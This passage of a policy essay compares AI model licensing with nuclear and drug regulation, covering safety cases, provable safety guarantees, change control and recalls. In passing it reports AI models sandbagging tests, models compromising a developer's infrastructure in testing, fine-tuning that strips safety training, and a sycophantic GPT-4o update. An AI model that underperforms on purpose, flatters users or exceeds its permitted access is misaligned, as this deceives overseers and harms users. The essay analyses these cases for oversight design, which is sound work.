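Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, did most of the safety case but left 40 percent of the hazards "open", including the danger from the hot pipe, and did not tell its customer how much work remained. The Ministry of Defence's project team later classed that danger as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

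Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led the people writing its safety case to treat the job as paperwork. In a 2017 speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he described such cases as self-fulfilling prophecies. He had seen argument diagrams yards long, and he warned that complexity can give false comfort. Few of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft knew that its safety case existed.

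An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Its last five models may have caused no catastrophe, its staff may like the new one, and the release date may be near. Someone then has to write a document concluding that the model is safe, and even an honest author could spend more time on the evidence for that conclusion than on the evidence against it.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Nuclear operators have not found that easy either. In June 2026 ONR replaced its guidance after a government taskforce called for a reset. ONR wants cases to become practical documents that operators use, rather than ones they produce mainly to satisfy the regulator (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). The government also wants new plants sooner and at lower cost, so critics may reasonably watch what operators leave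 out of their safety cases.

### Looking for reasons to say no

The Nimrod's safety case had an independent reviewer, so having one is not enough. A reviewer helps only by reading the case, understanding the system and being willing to challenge the people who wrote the case. For AI, the reviewer would need access to the model and more time to run new tests than the three days Apollo had with Astra.

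Reviewers can also ask for evidence against each claim. In Assurance 2.0, a method that Barrett and colleagues use, the people writing a safety case search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim or an argument might be wrong. They must either answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt. The last column of the table above lists a few defeaters, including the possibility that the model underperformed on purpose. To test for this, the developer could train a copy on similar but harmless laboratory problems and see whether its score jumps. If the test were inconclusive, the developer would have to weaken its claim.

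Haddon-Cave went further and recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would start with what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. They are right about the history, but it is weak evidence about whether two opposing cases would help. Paying a capable team to argue that a model is dangerous seems like one of the better ways to spend a review budget.

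Ryan Greenblatt, one of METR's investigators of the Hugging Face attack, doubts that developers should write safety cases. He thinks writing them is bad for developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a good safety case is to gather evidence of risk throughout development. Both sides seem to want this evidence gathered, but they disagree about whether a company that must end up with a persuasive document will gather it honestly.

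A newer problem is that an AI model can write a fluent safety case that nobody at the company understands. ONR expects operators to disclose significant use of AI in preparing a case. Barrett and colleagues would also test the decision-maker, who would have to explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and keep a register of any gaps in their understanding and whether those gaps mattered. Barrett and colleagues tried the method only on invented or theoretical decisions, so we don't know how a real chief executive would do.

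These remedies would probably have caught the Nimrod's hot pipe, which was already on the list of hazards. They help less with dangers that neither the authors nor the reviewers have thought of.

### Proof in place of persuasion

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a requirement stronger than a good argument. Above some level of danger, they would require a quantitative safety guarantee, meaning a proved bound on the probability of specified harm that is valid under a stated model of the world. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

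Their design has three parts. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI system took a given action. A safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier tries to prove that the action meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. In the strictest version, nothing the AI produces reaches the outside world until the verifier approves it, and a simpler backup system takes over if necessary.

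One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. An AI system proposes a sequence. The world model describes how sequences relate to disease, and the specification sets the highest acceptable risk that someone could use the product to cause harm. The machine makes the DNA only if the verifier can show that the risk is below that limit.

The verifier checks the proposed action and its consequences, so nobody has to understand how the AI system came up with the sequence. This is the design's most attractive feature, because it avoids the problem that made static analysis of trained models fail.

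Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Improvised testing is level 1, and automated red-teaming is level 4. At level 9 the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to read and check. They think a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above. On this scale, nearly all the evidence developers publish about frontier models is in the lower half.

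### The physics would have to come from somewhere

Reactor engineers already do something similar. When they analyse a loss-of-coolant accident, their computer code is the world model, the 2,200 °F limit is part of the specification, and the calculation serves as the verifier. They trust the answer because they have checked the code against experiments.

A guarantee for AI would depend on its world model in the same way, so the world model would have to supply the kind of knowledge that failure physics supplies for a reactor. The design still requires that knowledge, but about the world in which the AI system acts rather than about the inside of the system. For an AI system that controls a valve, that world consists of pipes and pumps, which engineers understand, but for a chatbot with a billion users it includes the users, whose behavior is less well understood.

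Some simple arithmetic shows how much rests on this. Suppose the verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the probability of harm is at most δ. Suppose also that the probability of the world model being wrong in a way that matters is at most ε. Then

probability of harm ≤ δ + ε.

A perfect proof can reduce δ to zero, but it does not reduce ε, the chance that the world model has missed something important. If ε is 1 percent, even a perfect proof cannot guarantee a risk below 1 percent.

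Small errors also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that takes n steps, with a chance of at most ε at each step that the world model is wrong. A proof that the system always meets its specification then becomes a guarantee that it does so with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the chance of error at each step, ε, is one in a million, a system that takes a million steps has only about a 37 percent chance of making no errors. To raise that to 99.9 percent, ε would have to be about one in a billion. Downer's objection to reactor risk estimates applies here too.

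Attackers have interfered with physical hardware to break into systems whose software had been proved correct. The proofs were valid, but the people who wrote them had assumed that the hardware would work correctly.

### Harm, people and biology

It is also hard to specify what the system must avoid. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could choose something easier to measure, but a powerful system may find ways to satisfy the measure while still causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but reply that most approaches to AI safety need somebody to define the desired behaviour, and that AI could help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict.

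People are also difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the verifier can prove that the specification holds for everything a person might do, instead of predicting what the person will do. This could work for a factory robot, where engineers might prove that its arm won't hit a worker wherever the worker walks, as long as nobody moves faster than a certain speed. It works badly for a system that answers questions, because a user might do terrible things with a true fact about chemistry, and a verifier that accounted for every possible use would block many useful answers.

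The lack of a physical theory that predicts failures is clearest in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not tell us whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to learn from data, which is why drug companies still need trials.

Critics of mathematical safety guarantees argue that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Proponents reply that an AI system could take over the world only if it could make long plans that work, which would require an accurate model of the world. If such systems are possible, then good enough world models must be possible too. But a dangerous system needs to be right about only one route to disaster, while the verifier's model has to be right about all of them. The dangerous system's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can read or check.

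They are more convincing when they say that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world and that they at least write theirs down. A regulator could then dispute each assumption separately, which is an advantage over a system card. But stating the assumptions does not make the guarantee true.

The best reply is to start with narrow problems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesis machines that cannot make certain known pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted place or after a set time. In these cases the specification is short, and engineers understand most of the environment involved. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal proofs will ever work for general-purpose neural networks, because they have been hard to use even on much simpler software. That doubt is weaker for narrow systems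 such as login controls and chips.

### Proofs have become cheap

In 2024, a strong objection to mathematical guarantees was that specialists needed a great deal of time to prove even simple properties of a program. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over most of this work, perhaps using a system trained to deal only with mathematics and a proof checker. The checker can be a few hundred lines of code, so people could trust a proof without trusting the AI that found it.

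The prediction that AI would be able to write difficult proofs came true sooner than many people expected. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. A version in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, was ready the next day. After that, a regulator who asked for a machine-checked proof about a piece of software could no longer expect to be told that nobody had the staff to write one.

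Mathematical guarantees will probably be useful first in cybersecurity, where much of what a proof must describe is code. AI could rewrite old software and prove that the new version lacks whole classes of flaws. Models like Mythos would then have fewer flaws to exploit, although an employee could still give away a password.

Better provers do much less for the other two parts of the design. A mathematician starts with an exact statement and accepted axioms, and Lean checks that the statement follows from the axioms. It can't check whether a set of axioms accurately describes a virus or a frightened crowd. AI may well help write better world models, but scientists will still have to test them experimentally, and some of those experiments will be slow or unethical.

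A proof about something narrow could still be good evidence in a safety case. In the biological example, the developer has to argue that an amateur would get stuck in the laboratory. A proof that every DNA synthesis machine would not produce any of the known pathogens on a list would strengthen that argument, however capable the model was. The developer would then have to show that plotters couldn't get an older machine and that the list included the pathogen they wanted.

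## What the licence covers, and what happens when the product changes

A safety case or a proof describes a particular system, so a regulator has to decide what counts as the system before licensing it. A reactor licence covers one plant at one site with a named operator, and the owner can't sell the plant without the NRC's consent. The FDA approves a molecule in a stated dose and form, made in listed factories, with a label that gives its uses.

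A frontier model is harder to define as a product. Its core is a file of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training. What the model does for a user also depends on the developer's standing instructions, the filters that block some requests, the tools it can use, and the rules about who gets access. A regulator that licensed only the weights would treat Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as one product, despite Fable's extra safeguards. If it licensed the complete service, it would have to review a new product every time the developer adjusted a filter.

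### What a regulator has to see and stop

Carpenter and Ezell group the conditions for approval regulation under scope, observability and enforceability.

Scope means that the regulator can identify the product and the firm responsible for it. This is difficult for AI because many people can alter a model after its original training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it (training it further) on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Scaffolding, software that helps a model plan, use tools and check its work, can make the model more capable without changing its weights.

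The company that offers a model to customers may also not have trained it. It may add its own safeguards, but it often knows too little about the model to test it thoroughly. AI has no equivalent of the doctors who prescribe drugs and can be sued for their mistakes.

Observability means the regulator can tell whether the required tests took place and can see the results. A drug company would struggle to run a secret trial, since it needs hospitals, patients and an FDA filing, but an AI developer can run thousands of evaluations on its own computers and report only the favourable results. Regulators watch banks much more closely. Carpenter and Ezell note that US regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter. Banks have departments that produce these figures because regulators demand them, so AI companies may be secretive partly because they have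 never had a regulator.

Enforceability means that the regulator can find and stop firms that never apply. Nobody can build a power reactor unnoticed, and health insurers help enforce the FDA's rules by refusing to pay for unapproved drugs. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, because training a frontier model takes so much of it that the companies renting out the chips would probably notice. But they wouldn't notice somebody fine-tuning a stolen model on a few machines, and a national regulator has little power over developers abroad. Carpenter and Ezell worry that developers could move to countries with looser rules, though in drug regulation, European standards were once weaker than American ones and moved towards them.

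Because the companies that train the most capable models are few and need enormous data centres, they come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but the people who modify models afterwards don't. A licensing law would probably have to place most of its duties on the original developer and assume that others will alter the models it releases.

### Permission to train, to use and to release

Reactor and drug regulators both step in before the product can hurt the public. A reactor's owner traditionally needs one permission to build and another to operate. Since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined licence, but the NRC still checks that the finished plant meets the licence's criteria before the owner loads fuel. A drug company can test a compound on animals without the FDA's permission, but not on people. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little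 risk that someone will seize and use it.

A model can be stolen or used inside the company before it is released, so a regulator could require separate permissions for training, internal use, and release.

A regulator deciding on a training permit would have no model to test yet, but it could examine the size of the planned training run, the previous model's test results, the security of the data centre, and the developer's plan for stopping if something went wrong. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers should avoid large jumps in capability between generations. That would make a training permit more meaningful, because tests of the previous model are better evidence about a slightly stronger model than about a much stronger one. But they warn that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so an increase in capability that was planned to be small might still turn out to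 be large.

The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Several groups have since asked for earlier controls. In September 2026 a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Senate leaders to require independent evaluations and called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in Britain's rules. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose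 how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposed in October that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This would let the government learn about risky internal use but would not stop it.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers it practical in principle to make developers evaluate a model before using it to build the next one, but he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that the model was safe enough. He is sceptical of new AI rules in general. He also finds it unclear whether proposals to ban AI from improving itself would cover a coding agent that tidies up a training program.

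A rule could avoid some of this if it were based on what the model can access instead of what its developer uses it for. For example, a developer might need permission before letting more than a certain number of copies run unsupervised, or before letting them change training code. People would argue about the number, but an inspector could check whether a developer had exceeded it. A release licence would still be necessary, because release could give access to attackers whom no company would hire.

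### What a reactor's operator can change without asking

Nuclear plants run for decades, and their owners constantly replace parts and rewrite procedures. If every change required a licence amendment, the NRC would spend most of its time reviewing amendments. 10 CFR 50.59 therefore lets operators alter the plant or procedures described in the safety analysis, or run tests that the analysis doesn't describe, "without obtaining a license amendment" if the change or test meets certain conditions.

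One condition is that the change does not alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits in the licence itself. A typical limit gives the operator 72 hours to repair a failed emergency diesel generator. If the repair takes longer, the plant has to shut down, even if the other generator works.

For other changes, the operator has to answer eight questions, which cover four concerns:

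- Would any accident or equipment malfunction in the safety analysis become more than minimally likelier, or its consequences more than minimally worse?
- Could the change cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result?
- Would it exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
- Would it depart from the methods of calculation in the safety analysis?

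If any answer is yes, the operator must apply for an amendment. The operator makes this judgement itself, keeps a written record, and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

The rule used to be stricter. Operators needed approval for any change that presented an "unreviewed safety question", and even a tiny increase in the probability of an accident could count as one, according to an NRC press release (1999). They also needed approval to change the technical specifications (Federal Register, 1999). The NRC's guidance for inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments*, describes the revision as a clarification with "some limited flexibility". eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* has a similar rule for operating programmes at newer plants.

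Minimal increases in risk can add up. Industry guidance that the NRC accepts generally treats a rise of up to 10 percent in an accident's frequency as minimal. The operator compares each change with the safety analysis "as updated", which includes its earlier changes. Eight successive increases of 10 percent would more than double the frequency (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). A plant might take decades to make that many changes, but a developer that updated its model every month could triple a risk within a year (1.1¹² ≈ 3.14) without seeking approval. An AI rule should require developers to compare each update with the last version the regulator reviewed.

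The operator's judgement can also be wrong. Around 2010 the owner of the San Onofre plant in California replaced its steam generators, which contain thousands of thin tubes carrying hot water from the reactor. The new generators had more tubes and a different internal structure, but the owner concluded under 50.59 that their design didn't need the NRC's prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked after less than a year of operation, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. The tubes had vibrated in a way the manufacturer's computer code had not predicted. Very little radioactive material escaped, but the plant never reopened. An AI developer would have to answer similar questions about a retrained model, without even an imperfect computer code to calculate the answers.

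The part of 50.59 about tests would be easier to adapt. Tests can be dangerous, as when the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test for which operators had disabled its emergency cooling. An AI evaluation that removes a model's safeguards and asks it to hack is somewhat similar. Under a rule like 50.59, a developer could run any test described in its safety case but would need permission for a riskier one.

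### Changing a drug or a medical device

Drug regulators sort changes by type. A company that wants to change a drug's formulation in a way that could substantially affect its quality or safety must file a supplement to its application and wait for approval. For a moderate change, it can usually go ahead 30 days after notifying the FDA, and sometimes immediately. It reports minor changes once a year. A new use for the drug generally requires new clinical evidence.

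A company can strengthen a drug's warning before the FDA approves the new wording, because a delay might hurt patients. AI developers should also be free to tighten a filter at once, but need permission to loosen it. Retraining fits this scheme less well, because nobody can be sure beforehand whether it will make the model safer or more dangerous.

The FDA has a more flexible arrangement for medical devices, including those that use AI. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how it will control the risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

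Suppose a program detects broken bones in X-rays. The plan might let the company retrain it for a new brand of scanner, as long as it still found at least 95 percent of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. The company would need to file a new application if it wanted the program to detect tumours too. This kind of plan is probably the best existing model for AI updates, but it works well here because the program does only one task and radiologists can supply the right answers.

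### One update under four rules

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The new version flattered people, praised bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it launched the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update about three days after finishing the launch.

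| Rule | What requires permission | Would this update have needed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.59 | A more than minimal increase in risk, or a new type of accident, as judged by the operator | Probably not, because OpenAI's tests had shown no serious problem |
| Technical specifications | A change to an operating limit in the licence | Only if the licence limited how OpenAI could train the model |
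| Drug supplement | A major change to the product | Probably, if the regulator treated new weights as a new formulation |
| Predetermined change control plan | A change outside the authorized plan | No, if the plan covered training on user ratings and the update passed the listed tests |

The drug rule looks best here, but it would have delayed every harmless update too. A reviewer who relied on OpenAI's tests might still have approved this update. The reactor rule and the change control plan would have helped only if someone had thought to test for flattery.

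OpenAI could undo the mistake within days because it ran the model on its own computers. For models like this, a regulator might allow modest updates without prior approval if the developer offered them to a small share of users first and kept the previous version ready. This would work poorly for an update that taught a model to make weapons, because one user could do great damage before the developer reversed it.

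### Watching after approval

The NRC has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. They have offices there, can go almost anywhere without notice, and move on after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Licence holders must tell the agency about a declared emergency within an hour, and they have 60 days to send a detailed report on many less urgent events. The NRC can order a plant to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

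Legislators have borrowed the idea of event reports for AI bills. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill published by Representative Trahan's office, defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorized access and exfiltration (copying material out of a protected system).

Drug companies must send the FDA reports of serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. These reports can reveal a new danger, but they can't establish how common it is, because many cases go unreported and the database doesn't record how many people took the drug. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors may have been more likely to report bleeding from a new drug than from warfarin, an older blood thinner whose risks they had known for decades.

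The FDA compared bleeding among users of dabigatran and warfarin with a pilot version of Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and medical records while leaving the data with the organizations that hold them. Researchers could count how many patients took each drug and how many of them bled. Bleeding was no more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin.

AI developers could have better data than the FDA in one respect, because those that run a model on their own servers can count every conversation and search them all for signs of trouble. But a developer who sees a question about chemistry seldom learns what the user did with the answer, whereas the FDA's Sentinel system can connect a prescription with a later hospital stay. An AI version of Sentinel would need to match developers' logs with reports from hospitals, the police and victims of cyberattacks,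 which would raise serious privacy problems.

The FDA can also require studies after approval, but companies are often slow to finish them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. By 2013, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to conduct further studies and had submitted another eight studies for review. The other 51, or 60 percent, were neither fulfilled nor under review. A regulator that licensed an AI model on condition that the developer studied it later would probably face the same delays, and in five years the model would be obsolete. The regulator would do better to give the licence an expiry date, so that the developer lost permission to sell the model if the studies were late.

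Restricting a product's use is less drastic than withdrawing it. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, under a programme that registers doctors, pharmacies and patients and requires pregnancy tests for women who could conceive. Anthropic similarly offers its Mythos model only to selected organizations, although it chose the restriction itself. Such limits depend on control over supply, which is easier to keep for a drug than for an AI model, because a pharmacy can't copy a pill but software can be copied.

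Withdrawing a drug can take years. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. By 2019 a larger trial had found no benefit, but the company contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023, exposing patients to whatever risks it had without good evidence that it helped. Four years would be longer than a frontier model's whole commercial life, so an AI regulator would need the power to suspend a licence before hearing the company's challenge.

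### Examiners inside AI companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would place federal examiners inside the companies developing the most advanced models. It cites the supervision of nuclear plants and large financial institutions as precedents. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while a model was still being developed. They would deal only with national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

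The examiners would work from a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. Standards officials, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The idea comes from the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and from biosafety levels, which set the precautions laboratories take with different germs.

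Embedded examiners would address several of the problems Carpenter and Ezell identify. They could see tests the company chose not to publish, watch internal use, and notice an update before customers did. They could also discover that a monitor was switched off without needing a theory of how models fail. The hazard scale would be harder to apply, because a biosafety officer can look up what a known virus does, while a model's hazard level would depend on evaluations that may miss what it can do.

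The framework gives its examiners access but no explicit veto. An inspector who can only report a serious danger has much less power than the NRC, which can close a plant.

Access doesn't guarantee independence either. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He found the supervisors too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Examiners who spend every day with an AI company's engineers, and might like to work for the company, could become just as deferential.

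Examiners could also come under pressure from politicians. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. But a company that doubted the examiners' independence would be less willing to show them its secrets, and the public would have less reason to trust their findings.

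### Whether anyone can recall a model

A regulator can withdraw a hosted model, one that runs only on servers the developer controls, by ordering the developer to stop running it. A bipartisan bill from July 2026, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security give such an order in certain emergencies. Businesses that rely on the model might suffer, so the regulator would want them to have a fallback, much as a plant needs another source of power when its reactor shuts down.

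The order would not affect copies elsewhere. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Other developers publish weights on purpose, which lets researchers study a model closely and companies run it without sending their data to anyone. Once thousands of people have the weights, the regulator can fine the developer and order websites to remove them, but can't find every copy. The House of Commons committee calls this "irreversible release" and wants stronger safeguards for it.

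Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers reassess a released model's risks when they learn something new about it, and update its safeguards to match. If the weights are open, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one can keep it and fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. A licence to publish weights would therefore have to be based on what the model could do without its safeguards and with better tools than existed at release.

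One practical rule would require developers to offer a model as a hosted service before releasing copies of it, so that they and outside testers could look for problems while the developers could still shut it down. This would reveal some dangers, but people might discover others later. In 1937, each bottle of poisonous sulfanilamide that FDA inspectors recovered made people safer, but recovering 99 of 100 copies of a model would achieve very little because the owner of the last copy could make more.

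## What licensing costs, and the errors regulators make

A regulator that can't recall a model has good reason to hesitate before approving it, but delay also harms people. Statisticians call approving something harmful or useless a Type I error, and refusing or delaying something good a Type II error. With a fixed amount of evidence, a regulator can make one rarer only by making the other more common. For example, the FDA could avoid every Type I error by rejecting every drug, but it would then reject every good drug too.

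Regulators tend to fear approving a harmful product (a Type I error) more than rejecting a good one (a Type II error). As the economist Alex Tabarrok explains in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), when the FDA approves a bad drug, reporters can find some of the people it killed and write about them. When it rejects a good one, nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved, so the dead lie in an "invisible graveyard". President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the American market, but an examiner is unlikely to get one for approving a blood pressure pill a year early.

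Beta blockers are the usual example of deadly delay. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, Thierer and Chilson (2026) note that the FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took much longer to approve it for high blood pressure. They cite estimates that delays to such drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. Those estimates depend on guesses about how many doctors would have prescribed the drugs. A fair count would also include the harm avoided because the FDA never approved practolol, a beta blocker that British doctors began prescribing in 1970 and that badly damaged some patients' eyes.

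The blame is less lopsided than it used to be. In 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental AIDS drugs, which made some victims of delay visible. The agency has since become much faster. According to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*, 32 of the 46 novel drugs it approved in 2025 had not yet been approved in any other country. People who would have benefited from a delayed AI model might never find out, so they are unlikely to protest. But the model's developer would complain loudly on their behalf, which dying patients could not always count on a drug's developer to do.

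### Paying for evidence and paying for a decision

*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The median drug cost $150 million in direct research and development. Including the returns investors could have earned elsewhere raises this to $193 million, and adding the cost of failed drugs raises it to $708 million. The mean is higher, at $1.31 billion, because a few drugs were very expensive. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), also counting failures and forgone returns, puts the mean at $879 million for 2000 to 2018. Hinton's figure of around a billion dollars is about right for the mean but high for the median.

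The FDA's review accounts for very little of this cost. In *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the FDA estimates that it spent about $2.8 million on a standard review of a new drug in fiscal 2024, and $4.7 million on a priority review, which it aims to finish in six months instead of ten. Even a priority review costs less than 1 percent of the median drug's $708 million cost.

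The FDA's review is also a small part of the time it takes to bring a drug to market. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* gives a median of 11.7 months from submission to approval for novel drugs in 2024, while Thierer and Chilson quote 10 to 15 years for the whole path from discovery. Some companies need more than one round of review. Among applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA approved 76 percent of priority ones and 68 percent of standard ones in the first round, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*.

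Drug regulation costs more than a few million dollars per drug, because companies run many of their trials knowing the FDA will ask for the results. But regulation accounts for only part of the $708 million, since doctors and insurers would want some evidence anyway, and much of the money is spent discovering that drugs don't work.

Reactor licensing costs divide in a similar way, although the regulator's fees make up a larger share. At the end of 2016, NuScale, an Oregon company, asked the NRC to certify its design for a small reactor. The application ran to about 12,000 pages, and the company made some two million more available for audits. NuScale says it spent over $500 million preparing the application. The NRC's fees came to roughly $70 million. The NRC finished its safety review in August 2020, after 42 months, and formally certified the design in January 2023.

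Ten months later, NuScale and a group of western utilities cancelled the first planned plant, whose estimated cost had reached $9.3 billion. The licensing fees were trivial by comparison. But safety requirements also affect how much steel and concrete a plant needs, and the owner's bills don't list that cost separately.

The 18-month limit that President Trump ordered in 2025 is less than half the length of NuScale's safety review. It may be achievable for a familiar design, since the NRC approved a more powerful version of NuScale's reactor in May 2025 after about 22 months. But a deadline doesn't produce evidence any faster, and it can make mistakes more likely. Nicholas Downing and his colleagues studied drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that those the FDA approved close to its deadline had nearly twice the rate of later safety problems. Drugs that it reviewed in under 200 days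 had less than half the usual rate, perhaps because they were the easy cases. Rushing to meet a deadline therefore seems riskier than reviewing a drug quickly, although a study like this can't prove that the deadlines caused the problems.

### How sure to be before approving

Drug trials commonly allow a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will look helpful, whether the disease is deadly or mild. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which error rate would do the least harm. An earlier version with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method in full.

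They assume that a drug either works or has only side effects, and that the two are equally likely before the trial. They measure harm on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Approving a useless drug harms each patient by c₁, which they set at 0.07 from US data on the harm done by medical treatment. Rejecting a drug that works harms each patient by c₂, the severity of the disease under existing care. They also count the harm to people who take a useless drug during the trial and to everyone who waits for a good one while the trial runs. A computer can then search for the trial size and pass mark that minimize the expected total harm.

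Once the trial is over, the best decision follows from a short rule. If p is the probability that the drug works, the regulator should approve it when

p × c₂ > (1 − p) × c₁, or p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

The last column here comes from that rule, and the others are from Montazerhodjat and Lo.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best Type I error rate | Patients per group | Approve if the chance that the drug works exceeds |
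|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 | 13% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 | 37% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 | 58% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual 2.5 percent is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

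The answers depend heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work, which is reasonable for phase 3, where about 55 percent succeed. If only one candidate in ten worked, a 27.9 percent error rate would mean that nearly three-quarters of the approved drugs were useless. The FDA is also less rigid than the comparison implies. It already accepts a greater risk of failure in drugs for patients who have few other options, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but it does so case by case. Isakov and colleagues would make the trade-off explicit, so that patients and companies could argue about the numbers.

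### When the mistake can't be undone

The same rule leads to a very different decision when the harm is irreversible and worldwide. Let q be the probability that a product is dangerous. The regulator should approve the product only if q is below c₂ / (c₁ + c₂), where c₁ is now the total harm from wrongly approving it and c₂ the total loss from wrongly refusing it. If a catastrophe would be a million times worse than doing without an AI model, the regulator should approve the model only if q is below about one in a million.

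In the drug analysis, c₁ stays small because a bad drug hurts only the people who take it, and the FDA can withdraw it later. A catastrophic model could kill people who never used it, and no later decision would undo those deaths.

Delaying a model does less harm than refusing it, since the regulator can still approve it later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a three-month delay leads to 100,000 deaths by slowing medical research, and that a catastrophe would kill a billion people. The delay is worth it if the extra testing lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. If no test result could change the decision, the delay causes those deaths without reducing the risk. Weak evaluations are therefore a reason to avoid both quick approval and long reviews that only repeat the same evaluations.

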